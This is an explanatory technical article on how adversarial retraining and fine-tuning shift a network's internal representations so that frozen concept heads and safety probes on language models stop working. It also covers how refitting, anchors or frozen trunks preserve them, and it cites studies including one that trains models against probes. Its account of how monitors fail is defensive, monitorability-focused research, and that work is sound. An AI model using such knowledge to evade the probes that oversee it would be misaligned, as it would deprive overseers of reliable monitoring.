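# Adversarial retraining and concept heads: how training a classifier's output can damage its concept predictors, and how to prevent it

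## A classifier with concept heads, and why its output is retrained

A concept head is a small predictor attached to an intermediate layer of a neural network classifier. If the classifier identifies the species of a bird in a photograph, a concept head might predict the colour of the wing from the values computed at that layer. After a classifier's first training, developers often train it further on inputs chosen or altered to make its answer wrong. This adversarial retraining is meant to correct the answer, but it can also change the layers that the concept heads use, and the heads may then stop working.

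Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a dataset that fits the bird example well: 11,788 photographs from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. A network for this task takes in a photograph $x$ and passes it through a stack of layers that ends in a list of numbers, $h(x)$. That stack is the trunk. The upper layers turn $h(x)$ into a species, which is the task output, $f(h(x))$, or $f(h)$ for short. Beside the upper layers sit the concept heads $c_1(h), c_2(h)$ and so on, one per attribute, and each gives a probability that its attribute is present. In the simplest case a head is linear:

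$$c_k(h) = \sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. All the values of $h$ on which such a head answers "red wing" lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ record nothing except where that boundary runs.

Fitting a head takes little work. The developer keeps the trunk fixed, runs some labelled photographs through it and fits $w_k$ and $b_k$ to the labels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes this method for heads that predict the class itself. The training signal is blocked between head and network so that the head has no effect on the network, and fitting the head is then a convex problem with no poor local minima. Running a head also takes little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which concerns filters against dangerous chemical, biological,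 radiological and nuclear requests, puts a linear probe on every layer of the language model Gemma 3 27B. This takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier.

A head fitted after the trunk is trained depends on what the trunk encodes. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary network, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for networks trained on the attributes from the start.

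### What an overseer does with the heads

An overseer, meaning whoever has to decide whether to trust the classifier, can use the concept heads to check whether the output is consistent with the predicted concepts. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" for a traffic-sign classifier. If the heads predict both red and octagonal but the task output is some other sign, the overseer knows that at least one prediction is wrong, even without the true label. The rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" is violated when the output is still "stop sign" but the octagon head predicts "not octagonal", and a test of outputs alone would count such an image as a success.

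Concept scores can also help detect an attack. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a small experiment in which an attack made a network classify random noise, and photographs of other things, as zebras. The scores for the concept "striped" were distributed differently on these images than on images of real zebras, so a monitor could use the difference to flag attacks. But this attack targeted only the class. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes attacks that target the concept predictions themselves, erasing some and introducing others, so an attacker who knows about the monitor might be able to evade it.

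The use Koh and colleagues care about most is intervention. A birdwatcher who cannot name the species may still see that the wing is black, so she can correct the wing-colour prediction by hand and have the network recompute the species.

All of this requires the heads to predict their concepts correctly. We measure this with concept accuracy, the share of held-out inputs on which a head's prediction matches the human label.

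### Side heads and bottlenecks

Overwriting a head's prediction can change the output only if the output is computed from that prediction. In the bird classifier described above, $f$ takes in $h$ and none of the heads' predictions, so replacing "red wing" with "black wing" doesn't change the predicted species. The output may not depend on the concepts at all. An accurate head shows that the trunk encodes wing colour in $h$, but doesn't show whether the upper layers use it.

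In a concept bottleneck, the output has to pass through the concept heads. The network computes $f(c(h(x)))$, where $c$ is the list of all the concept predictions, so $f$ depends on the photograph only through 112 named numbers, and changing one of them can change the predicted species. The bottleneck was somewhat less accurate on the birds. The best one that Koh and colleagues trained got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 16.2% for a network with the concepts as a side task. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) adds a skip connection, a path that carries information past the concepts to the output, so the output again depends only partly on the concepts. It also presents attacks that change the output while the concept predictions stay the same.

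A concept bottleneck does not necessarily make the output robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that models with a bottleneck resist geometric perturbations better but are more exposed to attacks on the concepts.

Damage from retraining is more of a concern with side heads than with bottlenecks, but most experiments that trained concepts and outputs together used bottlenecks. The difference affects how to interpret their results, because in a bottleneck the correction for a wrong species prediction passes back through the concept predictions. With side heads, it goes directly from the upper layers to the trunk and isn't tied to any concept.

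### Three training schedules

Koh and colleagues define three schedules for training a bottleneck. Here $a_{ik}$ is the human label of concept $k$ on photograph $i$, $y_i$ is the true species, and $L_C$ and $L_Y$ are the losses that penalize wrong concept and species predictions, respectively.

The independent schedule trains the two halves apart. Trunk and heads learn attributes from photographs, while $f$ learns species from the human labels:

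$$\min_{h,c} \sum_{i,k} L_C\big(c_k(h(x_i)), a_{ik}\big), \qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(a_i), y_i\big).$$

Once deployed, $f$ receives predicted attributes in place of human ones, with mistakes that were absent from its training.

The sequential schedule begins with the same training of trunk and heads. As Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, spell out, the developer then freezes the concept predictor and trains $f$ on its predictions:

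$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c(h(x_i))), y_i\big).$$

The joint schedule trains everything at once on a weighted sum:

$$\min_{h,c,f} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(c(h(x_i))), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_k L_C\big(c_k(h(x_i)), a_{ik}\big) \Big].$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to species errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without concept labels, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches that of the sequential schedule. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds, where joint training gave the lowest species error of the three schedules.

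The sequential and joint schedules can be used with side heads by replacing $f(c(h))$ with $f(h)$. The independent schedule can't, because it trains $f$ on human labels and humans can't label $h$.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over altered inputs:

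$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that maximizes the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss.

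Finding the exact maximum is out of reach for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back into the allowed set if the step has left it, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The developer then does an ordinary training step on the attacked image. Because the worst change depends on the current weights, the developer has to run the attack again after every update. One network trained this way on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attack its developers tried. They also found that withstanding strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does.

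For the bird classifier, $\theta$ covers the trunk and the upper layers, and $y$ is the species. The formula has no term for wing colour or beak shape.

In a looser version of adversarial training, people or programs search for any input on which the model does badly, somebody labels what they find, and the developer trains on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on text in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). It built a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model. The classifier took three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and gave one score for whether the new sentence introduced a physical injury. The project is good evidence on why developers retrain more than once, but the classifier had no concept heads, so the project provides no evidence on what retraining does to them.

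The team began with 166,210 labelled snippets and ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote sentences that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 0.05, which yielded 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce another 12,514. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and offered substitutes ranked by how far they lowered the score. After each round, the team trained a new model on all the data collected so far, so any head fitted to the previous model would have received its input from a different trunk.

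By the project's own measures, this helped. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure with the tool rose from 13 to 26 minutes, and performance on ordinary snippets held steady, with every version missing 2 or 3 injuries out of 2,447. Some months later, Daniel Ziegler gave a much more negative assessment under his forum name. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) reports that the classifier had failed to fit the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples (apparently the manual and tool-assisted ones together). At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, it rated more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had called about two thirds of them injurious. The filter actually used a cut-off near 0.002, but even that was not strict enough. After about 40 minutes with the tools, a colleague produced a sentence in which a character's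 eyes explode and he dies at once, which the classifier scored at 0.001.

One remedy dmz suggests is updating the model much more often. The team did so only once while collecting examples with its final tools. Contractors found simple tactics that worked and kept repeating them, and he suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of those tactics. Retraining after each small batch of examples might have stopped a tactic from working early on and forced the contractors to find others. He offered this as informed speculation, and the team moved on to simpler tasks instead of testing it on this one. If he is right, a classifier that has to withstand determined attackers needs to be retrained many times, and any heads attached to it will go through every round.

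### The heads during retraining

There are few direct measurements of what happens to the heads when developers train only the task output. The closest comes from *Attack logics, not outputs*, a follow-up to the position paper on stop signs. In it, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attached linear concept heads to the hidden layers of trained networks and compared several kinds of adversarial retraining, including retraining on standard PGD attacks, which target the final class. They report the following F1 scores for shape concepts on the original traffic-sign images, averaged over 15 runs. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

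| Network | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.988 | 0.857 |
| M3 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.782 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.999 | 0.951 |

All five scores fell, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than a fifth. The VGG-16 scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.311. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, at least one run must have ended below 0.5. The concepts were simple, the images were all of one kind, and the scores were nearly perfect at the start, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to 112 bird attributes, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that a drop can happen.

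Evidence from language models suggests that ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks, can also damage concept predictors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on two models and then fine-tuned the models. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

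A score may drop because retraining removed information about the sign's shape from $h$, or because $h$ still contains that information in a form that the old boundary no longer separates. Refitting the head on the changed trunk can help only in the second case, since in the first the information is gone. Which of the two does retraining the output usually cause?

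## How retraining the output damages the concept heads

Even a network with a single linear layer can produce both outcomes, and one line of algebra gives the exact effect of a training step on any of its concept heads.

### One training step

Let the trunk be a matrix $W$, so that $h = Wx$. The task output is a single score $s = v \cdot h$, positive for "cardinal" and negative for any other bird. A concept head for "red wing" computes its own score, $u \cdot h$, from the same $h$ and predicts a red wing when that score is above a threshold. (The squashing function $\sigma$ doesn't matter here, because it never changes the order of two scores.)

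The task loss $L$ depends on $W$ only through $s = v^\top W x$, and the derivative of $s$ with respect to $W$ is the matrix $v x^\top$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ at input $x$ therefore gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta \,\frac{dL}{ds}\, v x^\top.$$

To get the head's score on some other input $x'$, multiply by $u$ on the left and by $x'$ on the right. The score changes by

$$\Delta\big(u \cdot h(x')\big) = -\eta \,\frac{dL}{ds}\,(u \cdot v)\,(x \cdot x').$$

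This expression is exact for a linear trunk. It doesn't include the concept label of $x'$, so the step is as likely to make the head wrong as right.

The change is zero if any factor is zero. The slope $dL/ds$ is zero when the output already classifies $x$ correctly by a wide enough margin. The overlap $u \cdot v$ is zero when the head and the output use perpendicular directions of $h$. Directions for unrelated quantities are nearly perpendicular by default, since two random directions in 2,000 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02. But wing colour and species are related, and an output that relies on wing colour will usually have a $v$ that overlaps with $u$. So the heads most at risk are those for concepts the output uses, which are also the ones an overseer has most reason to consult.

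The last factor, $x \cdot x'$, is zero when the two inputs are orthogonal. Pixel brightness is never negative, so almost any two raw photographs have a positive product.

Freezing the head does not prevent this. The derivation already assumes that $u$ stays constant, but the score still changes because $h$ changes, which moves photographs across the head's fixed boundary. To protect the head, the developer has to stop $W$ from changing or add a training penalty for changes that damage the head.

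Retraining can damage even a head that starts out perpendicular to the output if the developer trains $v$ along with $W$. The same step then moves $v$ by $-\eta\,(dL/ds)\,h$, which changes the overlap $u \cdot v$ by $-\eta\,(dL/ds)\,(u \cdot h)$. If the head has a non-zero score on the training input, it overlaps with the output after one step, and the second step can damage it.

In a deep network, the formula holds approximately for small steps. The product $(u \cdot v)(x \cdot x')$ becomes the inner product of the gradients of the head's score on $x'$ and the output's score on $x$, both taken with respect to the trunk's weights. Having $u \cdot v = 0$ is no longer enough to protect the head, because a weight in an early layer of the trunk can affect both scores.

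### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x = (a, b)$, where $a$ is 1 if the bird has a red wing and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ measures something else, such as the background. At the start $W$ is the identity, so $h = x$. The concept head uses only the first coordinate, with weights $u = (1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.5, so it makes no mistakes. The output uses both coordinates, with weights $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ that the developer holds fixed.

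An attacker finds the photograph $x = (1, 0)$, a red-winged bird that isn't a cardinal. Its output score is 0.6, so the classifier calls it one. The developer retrains on this photograph with the hinge loss $L = \max(0, 1 + s)$, which is positive until $s$ has fallen to −1. Its slope is 1 all the way there. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves $h$ by $-0.1\,v = (-0.06, -0.08)$, and after $k$ steps

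$$h = (1 - 0.06k,\; -0.08k), \qquad s = 0.6 - 0.1k, \qquad u \cdot h = 1 - 0.06k.$$

| Steps | $h$ | Output score | Head score | Head's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.00 | red wing |
| 7 | (0.58, −0.56) | −0.1 | 0.58 | red wing |
| 8 | (0.52, −0.64) | −0.2 | 0.52 | red wing |
| 9 | (0.46, −0.72) | −0.3 | 0.46 | no red wing |
| 16 | (0.04, −1.28) | −1.0 | 0.04 | no red wing |

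The output is right from step 7 on, the head fails at step 9, and training stops at step 16. If the developer had stopped after 7 or 8 steps, both would have been right, but the next attack could easily flip an output score of −0.1. Adversarial retraining is meant to give the corrected output a safer margin, and the steps that add this margin also break the head.

Retraining also lowers the head's score on every other photograph of a red-winged bird, including real cardinals. Each of these photographs has the form $(1, b)$, so its dot product with the training photograph is 1 whatever the background, and the head's score falls by 0.06 per step. For birds without red wings, the dot product is 0 and the score stays at 0. By the end, the head predicts "no red wing" for every photograph. Concept accuracy falls from 100% to 50% if half the birds have red wings, but only to 90% if a tenth do, even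 though the head no longer detects any red wings.

### From drift to erasure

After 16 steps the trunk computes

$$h = (0.04\,a,\; b - 1.28\,a).$$

The first coordinate is 0.04 for a red wing and 0 otherwise. If a developer replaces $u = (1, 0)$ with $(25, 0)$, the scores are 1 and 0 again, and the old threshold works. The damage here is drift, because the first coordinate still encodes the concept, but at a scale the old head can't use.

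Now add some noise to $h$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It might come from low-precision arithmetic, or from other content that passes through the same coordinate. Before retraining, the two kinds of bird are ten standard deviations apart, and the head errs less than once in a million photographs. After retraining they are 0.4 standard deviations apart. The rescaled head multiplies the noise by 25 along with the signal, and even with the best threshold it gets 42% of photographs wrong, where guessing would get 50%. With noise of 0.01 the error is only 2.3%. The weights are the same in both cases, but the first is close to erasure and the second is drift. (Noise in the photograph itself is harmless here, because the trunk shrinks it together with the signal.)

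But the second coordinate now also contains the concept, as a shift of −1.28. If all the photographs had the same background, a refitted head could use that shift to predict the wing colour slightly better than the original head did. If the background varies widely, for example with a standard deviation of 10, the variation hides the shift, and a refitted head that uses both coordinates still errs about 42% of the time. So whether a refitted head can recover a displaced concept depends partly on what else affects the coordinate it has moved to.

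Drift is probably more common than erasure, because training in this model moves $h$ only along $v$, no matter how many photographs the developer trains on. Training a bird classifier with 200 species scores and fixed output weights could move $h$ along at most 200 independent directions. If the trunk outputs 2,000 numbers, that leaves at least 1,800 directions unchanged, and a concept that the trunk encodes redundantly should survive in some of them. The argument is weaker for a deep trunk, where training can also change the outputs of the lower layers.

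More training doesn't always do more damage. The head's score would reach zero between steps 16 and 17. If the loss required a larger margin and training continued to step 20, a red wing would give −0.2 in the first coordinate, and a refitted head could use that coordinate again by giving it a negative weight.

In practice, the way to tell the two apart is to refit the head and see how much of the loss comes back:

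$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{refitted}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{frozen}}},$$

where each $A$ is the head's score on held-out data. Without noise, the example has a recovery of 1. With noise of 0.1 and a varying background it has about 0.16, if half the birds have red wings.

Low recovery at one layer doesn't mean the whole network has lost the concept. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe to the input embedding and another after every layer, then reports the best result. That is the right test of whether a network still holds the information, but an overseer whose head is attached at one layer cares about recovery at that layer.

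A high recovery can also be misleading if the refitted head relies on something that merely accompanies the concept in the fitting data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an example from language models. A frozen probe and a refitted one both scored 1.000 on the kind of trial used for fitting, but on another kind of trial the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

### Frozen and refitted probes in language models

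The largest measurement of recovery comes from language models under ordinary fine-tuning. Duan fitted linear probes to two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four concepts: harmful prompts, prompts with personal information, prompts that call for a refusal, and high-stakes situations. Each concept had at most 1,000 labelled examples, and the high-stakes ones were synthetic. For each concept, Duan fitted five probes at each of six depths, using different subsamples, then froze the probes and applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model. This gave 2,520 cases, each comparing one probe before and after one update.

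Some of the updates quantized the weights, storing them with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. Duan trained these additions on general instructions, refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information.

Quantization did little harm. The median AUC changed by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and at most 3.3% of cases lost 0.05 or more. With fine-tuning, the median loss was 0.037 to 0.057, and 13.75% of cases ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. This difference is consistent with the one-step formula, since training steps repeatedly push $h$ along the directions the output depends on, while rounding errors push it in no particular direction.

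The concepts differed far more than one might expect. These figures cover all the updates, quantization included:

| Concept | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUC | Median change in AUC | Cases ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 35.9% | −0.024 | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 21.0% | −0.014 | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 7.9% | −0.005 | 0.0% |

The personal-information probes started from a lower AUC, with a median of 0.848, which explains some of the last column but not the first. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal information differently, which may be part of the reason these probes got worse. But other fine-tuning retrained refusals, and the refusal probes hardly got worse, so training on a concept's subject matter doesn't always damage its probe. Duan also suggests that personal information is a fine-grained feature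 of the text that may occupy directions in which $h$ varies little. A small movement of $h$ would then be large compared with the signal, but the study didn't test this.

Refitting recovered most of the performance lost in fine-tuning, with a median recovery of 0.981 in a check on 42 cases. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which involved running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map $A$ from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to $Ah$. On a separate grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, because a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or ended above 0.70. But the personal-information probes, which were the worst hit, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, so their repair was almost complete. Maps fitted to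 shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes worse, as expected if the real maps reverse an actual shift in the activations.

For these models and updates, then, the damage was mostly drift. But the evidence comes from only two models, the refitting check covered 42 cases, and a median is a poor guide to the few cases where a concept might actually have been lost.

Other studies agree in part. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 and found that probes for truth made fewer errors after fine-tuning than before, regardless of the number of labels. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and found that the probes remained usable, without refitting, on the chat and reasoning models derived from them. On one test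 set, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that reads only the prompt, but on another they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

In one study of training by reward, refitting a probe recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a version of OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on code. The prompts assigned a task to each of several names, and a probe had to identify the task assigned to one of them. A probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714 accuracy, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this doesn't distinguish rotation of the representation from loss of information, and another measurement, on what appears to be the same training run, shows no clear trend for refitted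 probes. Still, the result is relevant to adversarial retraining, because a reward also acts only on the model's output.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used different training objectives to produce drift and erasure in small models. Under continued training, frozen probes decayed almost to chance within 1,500 steps, and a map like Duan's restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and recovering the rest also required stretching and shearing. Another objective, which pulled the activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves, removed content that even new probes could not recover, but the model still predicted text as well as before. So a concept can disappear from the trunk without lowering the output's accuracy.

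### What AUC misses

Most of these figures are AUCs, and an AUC depends only on how a probe ranks its inputs. In the worked example, red-winged birds score higher than the others at all 16 steps. Without noise, the frozen head's AUC is therefore always 1, even in the last eight steps, when the head never predicts a red wing. Studies that report AUC will miss this kind of damage.

Shire and Kim (2026) found this in real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set the threshold of each harmful-prompt probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model with a later public version. Across 18 such cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

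The one probe that became too lenient resembles the red-wing head. After an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, it caught 36.5% of harmful prompts instead of 73.8%, while its AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. (That update also changed the model's configuration, so the weights may not be the only cause.)

This damage is easy to repair. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim chose a new threshold using 1,000 harmless prompts they had set aside, the false-alarm rate returned to within 4% of its target on average. For the red-wing head, the equivalent would be to set aside some photographs of birds without red wings and score them again after each round of retraining. In the example without noise, lowering the threshold is enough to repair the head.

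Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves, on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. For the same amount of training, the safety data changed the probe's false alarm rate more than the general instructions did. Since the probe detects harmful prompts, this fits the idea that training does more damage when the output being trained overlaps with the concept. Duan's results with refusal probes suggest the opposite. Neither study measured the overlap directly, so it is hard to know how well $u \cdot v$ would predict the damage in a large model.

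### Probes that use distances to anchors

A probe may also survive better if it depends less on the exact coordinates of $h$. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of example inputs, the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and describe every new input by its angles to them:

$$r_j(x) = \arccos \frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(a_j)\rVert}.$$

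The probe then takes the list of angles as its input. In the "local" version, $g(x)$ is the activation at one layer, and in the "global" version, it is the activations of several layers joined end to end.

To test these probes against model updates, Bakker and Louizos used prompts that are either unsafe or merely sound unsafe. They fitted probes to two sizes of Qwen2.5, froze them, and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The global probes joined six layers. The table gives the average loss in hundredths of AUC, as a range over four fine-tuning set-ups:

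| Model | Standard probe | Local anchored probe | Global anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

On the larger model, fine-tuning barely changed the global probes' performance, and their AUC had been above 0.99 beforehand, so they were both accurate and stable. But the local probes, which also use anchors, did worse than standard probes on that model. An anchored head at a single layer would also be unreliable in the worked example, because retraining turns $h$ by 88 degrees, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.04, -1.28)$, which changes its angles to anchors recorded before retraining.

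Bakker and Louizos also tried running the anchors through the updated model, so that they move with the inputs. This often helped the local probes, in one case cutting the loss from 13.0 to 6.7, but it made several of the global ones worse. So the anchors moving with the inputs can't be what protects the global probes. The protection may come mostly from joining six layers, if fine-tuning doesn't displace a concept in all of them at once. The comparison doesn't include a standard probe on all six layers, which would have shown whether the anchors add anything. For a classifier with concept heads, it would be worth first trying the simpler option of letting each head read several layers.

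### Should adversarial retraining do more damage?

Retraining the output probably damages the concept heads, though nobody seems to have measured drift (the concept is still encoded, but the head no longer reads it correctly) separately from erasure (the concept is no longer encoded). The language-model studies used mild updates. Duan trained low-rank additions to the weights, as did Bakker and Louizos, and no attacker chose the examples.

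In ordinary fine-tuning, the slope $dL/ds$ shrinks as the model fits its examples and the head's score stops moving, but in adversarial retraining each new attack raises the slope again. dmz thought that Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier needed many more rounds of adversarial retraining than it got.

Cancellation is another. Over a whole batch of examples, the head's score on $x'$ changes by

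$$-\eta\,(u \cdot v) \sum_i \frac{dL}{ds_i}\,(x_i \cdot x').$$

If the batch contains some red-winged birds that the output should score higher and others that it should score lower, their effects on the head partly cancel. But attackers tend to find one weakness and repeat it, as Ziegler's contractors did. If the weakness is that the output relies too much on red wings, the examples will be red-winged birds that aren't cardinals, and each one lowers the head's score.

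The attack also makes a contribution of its own, and this part never cancels. In the linear network, with $W$ still the identity, the most effective change of length $\varepsilon$ to an input is $\varepsilon v$ if a higher $s$ increases the loss, and $-\varepsilon v$ if a lower one does. This sign always matches the sign of the slope, so in the training step the two multiply to something positive. On a pure red-wing input, $x' = u$, the added change in the head's score is

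$$-\eta \left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right| \varepsilon\,(u \cdot v)^2,$$

which is negative or zero whichever way the example pushes the output. With the numbers of the worked example and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each attacked example takes 0.018 off the head's score. This stops after 20 examples, at a score of 0.64, because by then the output no longer responds to changes along $v$ and the attack has nothing left to exploit. So this effect would not push the head below its threshold of 0.5 by itself, but it would leave less room for the others.

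Adversarial retraining may damage the heads less than all this suggests. Small changes to the pixels may need only small corrections to the trunk, and adversarial training may favour features that suit human concepts better. Some of Duan's fine-tuning also dealt with the concepts themselves, whereas retraining a species output doesn't. In the nearest case with real attacks, one of Dankworth and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the heads were almost undamaged.

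*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a harsher case, in which the training signal came from the probe itself and so directly rewarded changes in what the probe measures. The frozen probe failed because the activations shifted across its boundary. Probes refitted during training still worked, although their directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees. If a concept can remain recoverable even after training against a probe, it should usually remain recoverable after training against errors in the output. However, the experiment concerned harmful text in language models, not small visual attributes.

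When a developer retrains a classifier's output against attacks, the frozen heads will therefore probably fail sooner than Duan's figures suggest, but refitting should repair most of them. Refitting needs concept labels after every round of retraining, though the developer can reuse one labelled set by running it through each new trunk. Even then, once retraining changes the trunk, the heads are unreliable until someone has refitted and checked them.

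## The case for freezing the layers below the heads

A developer who doesn't want to refit the heads after every round of retraining can leave the trunk as it is. A head's prediction is $c_k(h(x))$, so it depends on the photograph $x$, the trunk $h$ and the head $c_k$, and on nothing else. If retraining changes only the upper layers $f$, then

$$c_k^{\text{new}}\big(h^{\text{new}}(x)\big) = c_k^{\text{old}}\big(h^{\text{old}}(x)\big) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

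No measurement could give as much, because this covers every photograph, including those nobody has taken yet. It holds after any number of rounds, whatever attacks the developer trains on. It also costs no concept labels. The developer trains $f$ on species labels and doesn't have to test the heads again on the old held-out photographs, since concept accuracy there can't have changed. Alternating updates and joint training both change the trunk, so neither comes with such a guarantee. (In a concept bottleneck, training only $f$ on attacked photographs amounts to the sequential schedule.)

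### What exactly to freeze

The guarantee for a head holds only if every layer up to the one it is attached to is frozen. With heads at layers 4, 8 and 12 of a 16-layer network, a developer who wants to keep all three can train only the last four layers. Freezing only the first eight would leave more layers to train for correcting the output, but the developer would then have to refit the head at layer 12. So it makes sense to attach each head at the earliest layer where it is accurate enough, which may be early for a colour and later for a shape.

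Freezing the weights isn't always enough. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch and keeps running averages of them for use after deployment. These averages change whenever a batch passes through in training mode, even when the weights are frozen.

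Suppose that in the worked example the first coordinate of $h$ passes through such a layer, whose running mean starts at 0 and whose standard deviation is held at 1. The developer retrains on batches of red-winged birds, whose first coordinate is 1. With a common setting, each batch moves the running mean a tenth of the way towards the batch's mean. After seven batches the running mean is 0.52, so a red wing scores 0.48 and the head predicts "no red wing". To prevent this, the developer has to run the frozen layers in deployment mode throughout retraining.

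Some optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, so the developer should leave the frozen weights out of the optimiser. An easy check for all of these mistakes is to run a few hundred stored photographs, labelled or not, through the heads before and after retraining and compare the scores, which should agree up to rounding error.

### The worked example with a frozen trunk

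In the first run of the example, the developer trained the trunk $W$ with the output weights $v$ fixed, and the head failed at step 9. Now let $W$ stay the identity and train $v$ instead, on the same red-winged bird $x = (1, 0)$ that isn't a cardinal, with the same loss and step size. The derivative of $s = v \cdot h$ with respect to $v$ is $h = (1, 0)$, so each step lowers the first output weight by 0.1:

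$$v = (0.6 - 0.1k,\; 0.8), \qquad s = 0.6 - 0.1k, \qquad u \cdot h = 1.$$

Training again stops after 16 steps.

| After 16 steps | Trunk trained | Trunk frozen |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ for an input $(a, b)$ | $(0.04a,\; b - 1.28a)$ | $(a,\; b)$ |
| Output weights $v$ | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0.8) |
| Output score for $(a, b)$ | $-a + 0.8b$ | $-a + 0.8b$ |
| Head score for a red wing | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The two runs have the same output function after every step because $v$ starts with length 1 and $W$ starts as the identity. With other starting values, they would learn at different speeds and could end up with different outputs. Training on a single photograph has produced an equally poor classifier in both runs, and a red wing now counts against a bird's being a cardinal. However, only the frozen run still has a working head.

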